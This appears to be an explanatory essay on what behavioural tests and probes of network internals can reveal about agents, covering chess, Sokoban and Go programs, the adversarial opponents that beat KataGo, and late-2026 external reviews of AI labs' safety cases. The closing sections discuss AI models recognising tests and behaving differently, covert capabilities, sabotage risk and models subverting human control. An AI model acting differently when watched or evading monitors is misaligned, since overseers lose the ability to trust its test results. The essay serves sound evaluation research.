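AlphaZero learned chess through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules, which it uses to search through possible moves. Its victories over other chess programs already showed that it could judge positions very well, but not whether it judged them in terms a human player would recognise.

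McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to read human chess concepts, such as checkmate threats and king safety, from each layer of the network at different stages of its training. Many of the concepts became much easier to read as AlphaZero learned.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also studied the network's estimates of who was winning, without using its activations. It fitted a weighted sum of the pieces on the board to these estimates. As training went on, the weights approached the values that chess players traditionally give the pieces, such as about nine pawns for a queen. The number of pieces became a good predictor of the estimates early in training, while subtler concepts such as king safety became important later.

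The probes in this study are weaker evidence than the Othello probes because the researchers did not change the activations to see whether AlphaZero's choices changed. Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar concepts by searching for patterns in the activations that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if training another network on examples of it helped that network choose similar moves in new positions.

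Four chess grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, all four did better on new ones. Practice alone might have helped, and four people is a small sample. Still, the experiment tests the concepts by what people or networks can do after learning them, so it doesn't depend on how well a probe matches a label.

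### Future moves in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods. It normally searches through possible moves, but its network can also choose a move in a single pass. It often solves puzzles this way, even when the benefit of a sacrifice appears only several moves later. The network may work out what will happen after the sacrifice, or it may recognise a pattern in which such a sacrifice is usually a good move.

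*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) reports that Leela's network represents its own best future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on them. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, which made this easier to test. The researchers took puzzles that the network could solve and changed each position slightly so that the solution no longer worked. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed position into the original. This made little difference for most squares, but the effect was unusually large for the square to which the player would move on the following turn, even though the network had to choose only the current move.

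Parts of Leela's network also carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A probe predicted the player's best move on the following turn with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line of play.

This is closer to knowledge of transitions than anything the Othello studies found, because a good move on the next turn depends on how the current move and the opponent's reply will change the board. However, the researchers chose puzzles that reward looking ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also don't show that Leela could predict the result of an arbitrary sequence of bad moves, as a full transition function could.

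*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. It reports that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, though both abilities depend heavily on the position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) examined which move each layer of Leela's network would choose. The network sometimes found the correct solution in its middle layers and then replaced it with a safer move. A behavioural test would count this as a failure, even though the middle layers had found the solution.

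### Do interventions assume what they are meant to prove?

Richens and colleagues object to activation interventions because expecting a sensible response comes close to assuming that the network has a causal model. The Othello researchers didn't have to assume a sensible response, because they measured how well the network's predictions matched the altered board.

An intervention on activations also differs from the environmental changes that Richens and Everitt studied, whose consequences the agent has to work out. Othello-GPT doesn't have to work out what the intervention means, because its later layers receive an altered board and find the legal moves as they do for any other board. If those layers treat the altered activations like natural ones, the network needs only the ability it had already shown in ordinary games.

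The causal condition that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 doesn't assume that a network is competent, so one that had learned the wrong rules could still have a causal representation of the board. But the Othello researchers scored predictions against the true rules, so such a network would have failed their test even if it used its representation consistently.

The network may also undo part of an intervention. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that when they changed a disc at one layer, the next layer could change it back. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they intervened at enough layers. A researcher who had tried only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the board.

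An intervention can also appear to succeed by pushing the network directly towards certain moves instead of changing its representation of the board. This could happen if researchers adjust hundreds of activations separately for each position. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler intervention that makes this unlikely. To change a given disc, they added the same numbers to the network's activations in every position, but the moves that became legal depended on the other discs. Those numbers couldn't have contained the right moves for every position, so the network must have combined the altered disc with the rest of the board.

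## Sokoban and Go: comparing behaviour with what is inside

Researchers concluded from a model-free agent's behaviour in the puzzle game Sokoban that it plans, and others later examined the internals of the same kind of network to check. Go programs that could beat any human turned out to misjudge a type of position that amateurs handle easily.

### Inferring planning from behaviour

A Sokoban player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

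Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network called DRC on Sokoban with a model-free actor-critic method. The network has three layers and runs through them three times per observation before acting. Its activations form a grid that matches the board. They gave the network no transition function or search procedure.

They chose to judge planning by behaviour alone. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from few examples and do better with more time to think. DRC met all three expectations:

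- It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to plan with a learned model.
- When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.
- When the researchers held the agent still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels. A recurrent network without the grid structure didn't improve.

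Success on new levels is weak evidence of planning, because good rules of thumb also work on new levels. A network with no memory solved 96% of them. The benefit of extra time is stronger evidence, since the board stayed the same and the agent gained only more computation. But a network could use that time to apply its rules of thumb repeatedly, without predicting where its moves would lead.

### Reading the plan

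Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC network. They trained one linear probe to read, for each square, the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off that square, and another to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Together, the probes' outputs for all the squares form a plan.

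Each probe used only the 32 activations at its own square in one layer. Probes given the raw board did far worse, so the probes weren't computing the plan themselves. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the plan decoded by the probes matched its later moves steadily better, an improvement that the behavioural test had suggested.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to make the agent plan the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, both with this change and when the researchers added random vectors of similar size.

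| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Simply disturbing the network was sometimes enough, but the probes' vectors worked much more often. Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps of early training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well.

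### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found that the agent sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. They suspected that the agent was gaining time to plan rather than making a mistake.

Several experiments supported this. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path for at least 30 steps afterwards in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions of the network with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and these did much of their stalling by waiting.

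None of those experiments requires access to the activations. The probes added evidence of what the network did during loops. At the start of a loop, its plan was less accurate than at comparable moments in other games, scoring 51% against 68%. The plan then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops. However, a probe could barely detect whether the agent was in a loop, so there is little sign that the network represents that it is stalling.

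Extra time didn't always help. With six waiting steps, the agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% of levels that it had previously solved.

The extra-time test can also miss a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues probed a network with no memory, which restarts its calculation at every step and so can't gain from waiting. The probe could still predict the network's box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy.

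### Part of a transition function in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a way to read DRC's plan without a probe, described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some of the network's channels stand for moves in a particular direction, and each channel has one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for wiping the other 37.

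The researchers could then see in the weights how the network builds a plan. If a "right" channel is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, and the other directions work the same way. The weights therefore encode where each move leads. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it so that another can replace it. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

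This is part of a transition function, which a model-free agent learned and uses to choose its moves. The theorem of Richens and colleagues cannot show that the agent uses it. Having identified the weights that lengthen paths, the researchers also strengthened them, which enabled a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

The agent's channels don't record the length of a route, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes because the two ends of that route meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer one. Since each step carries a penalty, someone who saw only the agent's behaviour would probably infer, wrongly, that it compares the total penalties of the two routes.

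It is less clear whether DRC searches in the usual sense, by comparing complete plans and picking the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it did, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. The 2025 study found a more local competition, in which conflicting moves on the same square suppress each other until the strongest remains. The behavioural tests had correctly indicated that the agent plans, but they couldn't have revealed how it does so.

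### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself. It uses the rules of the game to search ahead, so it has an exact transition function from the start. It still has to learn how to judge positions and which moves are worth considering.

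In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won because KataGo failed to detect the danger to a large group of its own stones when the group formed a ring.

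| Search steps by KataGo per move | Games | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 search steps, and with 10 million it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The opponent that beats it loses to amateurs, so it can't be winning through general skill. A Go expert on the team studied the opponent's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

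People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's value estimates would have misled an auditor as badly as its record of wins, because they typically gave it over a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games. By May 2023, a retrained network won all 50 games against the original opponent with only 32 search steps per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 search steps per move.

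Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated between training an opponent and retraining KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. They trained an opponent against each defended program.

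| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These four opponents all exploited rings. Another opponent found a different weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91% of games when the network used 512 search steps.

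The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained opponent won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest opponent nearly every time, but the next opponent usually found another version of the ring. People see only slight differences between these versions and find them about equally easy to defend against. The program seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common.

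An unsuccessful attack didn't prove that a program was safe. In three of the nine rounds, the new opponent did rather badly, so the program looked secure, but the final opponent beat those versions of the program too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

### What may cause the error

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, reported in a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that editing the position to break the ring often removes the misjudgement, even if other important features stay the same. Wu has suggested that the network evaluates a group's safety using a local method that fails on some large groups.

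A Go network could misjudge a ring of stones by miscounting the empty points next to it. Suppose a group has three such points, and each stone passes a running total to its neighbour. The total at the far end of a line of stones is three, but in a ring the total can come round again, so the network might count each point twice and get six. The group would then look much safer than it is. *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* points out that the correct count needs extra memory to track which points have already been counted, so the flawed method is simpler to compute.

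There is some evidence from inside the network, but it doesn't establish this mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a position containing a ring with those on the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. The activations were similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Retraining on ring positions had changed the same channels, which suggests they are involved in the error.

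The transformer's losses show that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so it may rarely lose a ring and get little training signal towards the correct rule. This fits Wu's explanation, because a transformer could learn the same shortcut if the shortcut seldom lost it games in training.

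### Training opponents to find weaknesses

Researchers now measure how easy a policy is to exploit by training opponents to beat it. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such opponent beat a trained fighting-game policy in 96% of matches on one side and 91% on the other. People could also beat some of the policies fairly consistently with simple tactics.

A low score can be misleading if a policy avoids losing by doing very little. *GARIP* (2026) therefore uses board games that always end. It also shows that policies trained by self-play aren't always easy to beat. In one small game, a newly trained opponent won only 25% of games against a policy trained by ordinary self-play.

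### Showing an ability and ruling out a gap

The Sokoban researchers asked whether a network had an ability, and a few well-chosen tests could provide good evidence that it did. Trusting a Go program in every position requires knowing that it has no serious gaps, which is much harder to establish from its wins. If dangerous rings of stones arose in one ordinary game in 10,000, a program that lost all of those games could still win 99.99% of the time. An opponent trained to exploit the program can make these rings arise in almost every game.

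The Sokoban agent has gaps too. On one level, it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, removing one to make room for the other until time runs out. Its success rate also depends on how the levels are chosen. Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved 99.3% of ordinary levels but only 76.6% of a harder set, which Guez and colleagues had made by keeping only levels that a weaker network failed ten times.

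Looking inside KataGo's network wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem any sooner, because before the attack researchers had no obvious reason to ask how it represented rings of stones. They knew which activations to compare only after the trained opponent had found positions where KataGo failed.

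## Which safety claims behavioural measurements can support

A few well-chosen tests gave good evidence that the Sokoban network plans, but no number of wins could have shown that KataGo had no blind spot. Safety arguments about AI systems usually contain claims of both sorts. Suppose a hospital is about to buy a delivery robot, or has just had an accident with one. Its staff might want to establish any of these claims:

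- The robot knows a certain fact, such as that the ramp is slippery after cleaning.
- It doesn't know a certain fact, such as the code for the medicine store.
- It will act acceptably in a new situation, such as on a ward it has never visited.
- It foresaw the harm it did when it took a short cut and knocked a patient over.

### Showing that an agent knows something

Behaviour can establish that an agent knows a fact, because success at a task that depends on the fact sets a minimum on what the agent knows. Suppose the staff put the robot's charger behind one of eight identical doors, which they pick at random. They let the robot watch, then take it away for an hour. A robot that remembered nothing would choose the right door one time in eight. If this robot chooses correctly 90% of the time, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum for the information I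 that its choices carry about the door:

I ≥ log₂ 8 − H(0.1) − 0.1 × log₂ 7 = 3 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 2.25 bits

Here H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 0.1. Identifying the door exactly takes 3 bits, so the robot has at least three-quarters of the information it needs. It may have all 3 bits but sometimes take a wrong turn. The minimum holds for any robot, whatever the internal structure of its network.

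The staff still have to check that the information came from the robot's memory. If the charger hums, the robot could find it without remembering anything. Similarly, the simulated "fraudsters" passed tests of object permanence without having it.

Success at one task also doesn't show whether the agent uses the fact in others. That matters little if the worry is that a system has a dangerous ability, because one clear demonstration is enough to prove that it does. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed.

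### Showing that an agent doesn't know something

Failing a test is evidence that an agent lacks some knowledge only if the agent would have passed if it had that knowledge. Any system may perform below its ability on a test, by accident or on purpose.

Suppose the hospital's staff think it equally likely that the robot knows the code for the medicine store and that it doesn't. They reward it for opening the store, and it fails. If a robot that knew the code would open the store nine times in ten, one failure lowers the probability that this robot knows it from 50% to 9%, and a second lowers it to 1%. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that a robot with the code would never use it in these tests, perhaps because it doesn't connect the code with the keypad. One failure then lowers the probability only to 27%, and the staff would need a different kind of test to bring it below 23%, however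 many failures they saw.

Researchers have measured knowledge in language models that doesn't appear in the models' behaviour. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three openly available models factual questions to answer from memory. For each question, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and defined a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which it scored the correct answer higher. For example, two correct answers and eight wrong ones make 16 pairs, and a model that ordered 12 of them correctly would score 0.75. They calculated this share once from the probabilities the model gave to each answer, and once from a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations.

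The probe scored an average of 40% higher in relative terms. In some cases, the probe ordered every pair correctly but the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. Someone who saw only those attempts would reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the fact.

Part of the gap is the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it. But the researchers' comparison already allowed for this, because ranking the same candidate answers by the model's own probabilities also put fewer pairs in the correct order than the probe did. The probe may still have supplied some of the skill itself, which is a common concern with probes.

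An agent may also hold information that it had no reason to use during training. For example, the Reacher agent's value estimates supported plans for velocity goals.

The best evidence that an agent doesn't know something often comes from its history. If the hospital chooses a new code at random after the robot's training and never sends it to the robot, the robot can't know the code unless it has seen a nurse type it in. This reasoning works for passwords and random numbers, but not for anything the agent could have worked out from its training data, such as how to pick the lock.

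To set an upper limit on a system's general abilities, evaluators look for tasks hard enough that it fails, but they may run out of such tasks. METR could not set a limit for Claude Mythos 5 with its 38 tasks, and would have needed more hard ones to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and some evidence from Anthropic.

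Public use can strengthen such a judgement. METR (2026) reviewed the risk that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage its users or developers, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Many users have strong reasons to get all they can out of a model, so if they don't find an ability, that is better evidence that the model lacks it than a few days of testing would be.

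### Acting acceptably in a new situation

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 independent trial deliveries without an accident. If its true accident rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.003, so the staff can conclude with 95% confidence that the accident rate is at most 0.3%. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were higher than 0.3%, more than 95% of such sets of 1,000 deliveries would include at least one accident.

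For a large number of trials N, the limit is roughly 3/N, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million deliveries without an accident. A limit of 0.3% is not very reassuring for a widely used system, because robots that made 100,000 deliveries a day could have 300 accidents a day without exceeding it.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and drawn from the same mixture of situations the robot will meet in use. The table shows how quickly the limit rises when these conditions aren't met.

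| The 1,000 trials without an accident | Upper limit on the accident rate in use |
|---|---|
| Independent, and drawn like the situations in use | 0.3% |
| Only 20 different situations, each repeated 50 times with the same result | 14% |
| Independent, but some situations are up to 10 times as common in use | 3% |
| Independent, but 1% of deliveries in use are of an untested kind | 1.3% |
| Independent, but 10% of deliveries in use are of an untested kind | 10.3% |

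In the second case, the staff have really made only 20 observations. In the third, the accident rate could rise up to tenfold, if every accident happens in the situations that have become more common. In the last two, the robot might have an accident every time it meets an untested situation, and the tests provide no evidence against this.

An adversary can make the limit meaningless by seeking out a rare weakness, as KataGo's opponent did. If a situation becomes 1,000 times as common as it was in the tests, the limit rises from 0.3% to 300%.

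The agent may also be able to tell tests from ordinary use. All 1,000 trials would then share a feature that is missing afterwards, and the agent might behave differently without it. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that its developers don't intend. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. Similarly, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it's hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

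To draw conclusions about untested situations, an observer needs a theory of how the agent chooses. One possible theory is that the agent maximises a known goal using accurate beliefs about its training environment. Bellot and colleagues show that, even under this assumption, the observer may be unable to rule out any of the agent's possible decisions after the environment changes.

### Checking plans against an extracted model

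Another proposal is to extract a transition function from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. Richens and colleagues mention predicting an agent's behaviour in safety-critical settings as one benefit of having its world model. To check a robot, for example, an inspector would run their algorithm on its policy, simulate its next plan with the recovered transition probabilities, and stop the robot if the plan was too likely to reach a forbidden state.

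The number of queries is manageable only in small environments. With 50 attempts at a move, the algorithm may have to try about 50 goals to find the point at which the robot switches. If the robot's choices switch only once, the algorithm can halve the range each time and try about six. An environment with 625 states and five actions has almost two million probabilities, so even with halving the algorithm needs about 12 million goals, which would take four and a half months at one second per answer. An inspector who already knew the five cells that each action could lead to would need only about 94,000 goals, or 26 hours.

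Errors also accumulate over a plan. Suppose each move has two possible results, and each estimated probability is off by at most ε. The estimated chance of reaching a forbidden state within H moves can be off by as much as H × ε. At a goal depth of 101, the error bound for a probability of 0.7 was about 0.07, so the estimated risk of a ten-move plan could be off by as much as 0.7. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 for the whole plan would require each estimate to be within 0.005, which takes goals with a depth of about 18,700 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1. The real errors would probably be much smaller, but a safety check that relied on this would no longer have a guarantee.

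Rare accidents are especially difficult, because the extracted model may leave them out altogether, and a dangerous plan would then look safe.

The method also depends on the agent's competence, because the extracted model shares the agent's mistakes. If the robot learned to drive on dry floors, a fast run down a wet ramp will look safe in the inspector's simulation. The check can't find plans whose danger comes from the agent's errors about its environment. It is better at finding plans that the agent's own model predicts will be dangerous, as when the robot's reward ignores patients and the quickest route goes through a crowd of them.

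An inspector with an independent model of the hospital can simulate the plan in that model instead, and compare the two models to see what the robot has misunderstood. The extracted model would be most useful where the robot understands the hospital better than the inspector does, but that is also where the inspector is least able to confirm that the robot is competent.

For many agents, nobody can list the states, since just thirty yes-or-no facts about a computer system define about a billion of them. The inspector would also have to specify which states are forbidden, which is hard for harms that nobody has thought of. The proposal is more promising for a robot in a warehouse with a good floor plan than for a general-purpose assistant.

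### Foreseeing harm

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether the robot expected it. They can use behaviour alone to bound how much harm a competent agent believed its decision would cause, but not to determine the exact amount.

Investigators can still test whether the robot could have predicted the accident. They could recreate the corridor with a dummy in place of the patient and reward the robot for betting correctly on whether its short cut would knock the dummy over. If it bets correctly across many variations of the scene, its policy contains the information needed to predict such a collision. That evidence would be enough to apply a rule that held the hospital responsible for harm its robot could have predicted.

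It is harder to show that the robot made the prediction at the time. If its reward had nothing to do with patients, it may have chosen the short cut without predicting what would happen to them. If it had moved its fragile cargo to the far side just before it hit the patient, a natural explanation would be that it expected the collision, but it could also have had a habit of protecting its cargo near people.

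The internals can provide more direct evidence, such as the plans that probes read in the Sokoban network. If investigators found that the robot's plan included the collision before it happened, they would have good reason to conclude that the robot foresaw it. They could reconstruct the activations afterwards if the hospital had kept the robot's exact inputs and weights. They would also have to show that the activations represented a collision with a person and not just an obstacle on the route.

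### How much access evaluators need

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, outside auditors of leading AI systems could mostly just send queries and read the answers. The researchers pointed out that auditors with access to the weights and activations could search for inputs that cause failures by using the network's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. These auditors could also train the model further to see whether it had abilities that ordinary prompts didn't bring out, and study how it reached its answers. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

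These forms of access help with different claims. Further training makes it less likely that a model that seems ignorant is failing to show what it knows. A search for failures makes it less likely that good results are due to a lucky choice of tests. The attack on KataGo didn't need the weights, but it used unlimited queries, which the owner of a commercial system may not allow.

More recently, the argument has moved beyond the network itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises testing only the final version of a model shortly before release. Some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, when the company uses the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, also cites models' awareness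 of being tested as a reason for deeper access.

However, access to a policy's internals doesn't solve the problem of proving that it doesn't know something. A probe that finds a fact shows that the activations contain it, but a probe that finds nothing may be testing for the fact in the wrong way, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT were. The score from Gekhman and colleagues' probe is likewise only a minimum for what the models know, because a better probe might find more. Interventions can mislead too. KataGo's blind spot was discovered by attacking it, not by inspecting its network.

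Behavioural and internal evidence are most useful together when they fail for different reasons. A probe may detect an ability that a model hides in tests, and an attack may expose a weakness that nobody thought to probe for. But a probe trained on ordinary inputs can also fail in an unfamiliar situation, so evaluators with internal access still need to ask how the tests differ from use.

### What evaluators could conclude in late 2026

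In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims the company didn't intend. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

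Their agreement therefore rests mainly on a claim about what the models can't do, which assumes that the models would have shown such abilities if they had them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document under review, makes the same kind of claim. It combines eight claims about misalignment, and the first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

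Anthropic supports another of the eight claims, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether all four could fail for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If they failed independently, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. If there were a 10% chance of a shared flaw that made all four fail, and they otherwise failed independently, all four would miss it about 11% of the time.

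Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced better terms for future work. Six METR staff would receive access similar to employees', an arrangement the company compared to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

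Even when evaluators had greater access, the public saw little of the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

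OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with four outside assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
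- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It will have samples of the model from different stages of training, along with records from the company's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

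The terms limit what the public can learn. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but are not allowed to publish results about such models. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This text could help show what a model foresaw, if it reflects how the model really decides. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

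Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise. The post also quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

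### What a combined argument would need

A safety argument can combine evidence from a system's behaviour, internals and history. For each kind of claim, the table lists the evidence that would be enough and the premise that would still need defending.

| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Remaining premise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows a fact | It succeeds well above chance at varied tasks whose right answers depend on the fact | No other cue or simple rule would produce the same success |
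| The agent doesn't know a fact | It fails varied tests, even after further training meant to bring the knowledge out, or records show that the fact never reached it | It would have shown the knowledge, or could not have worked the fact out from what it did receive |
| The agent will act acceptably in a new situation | It passes enough independent trials, opponents trained to make it fail do not succeed, and there is a known limit on how use can differ from the tests | The new situation falls within that limit, and the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test |
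| The agent foresaw the harm it did | It can predict such harm in tests, and its activations before the act contain a prediction that affects what it does | The activations represent that harm, and the reconstruction matches what happened at the time |

The hospital could make a reasonable case for its robot on these terms. It could map its wards, limit the robot's speed on ramps, and keep it out of areas that differ too much from those in the trials. Each measure makes a premise easier to defend by changing the robot's surroundings, so nobody has to learn more about its policy.

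Developers of general-purpose models have less control over where people use them, which is one reason safety arguments have relied so heavily on limited capability. That support weakens as models improve, and evaluators need harder tests to establish it again for each new model. METR had already run out of hard enough tests with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Without relying on limited capability, developers would have to show how their models will act in new situations, and Cotra observes that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.
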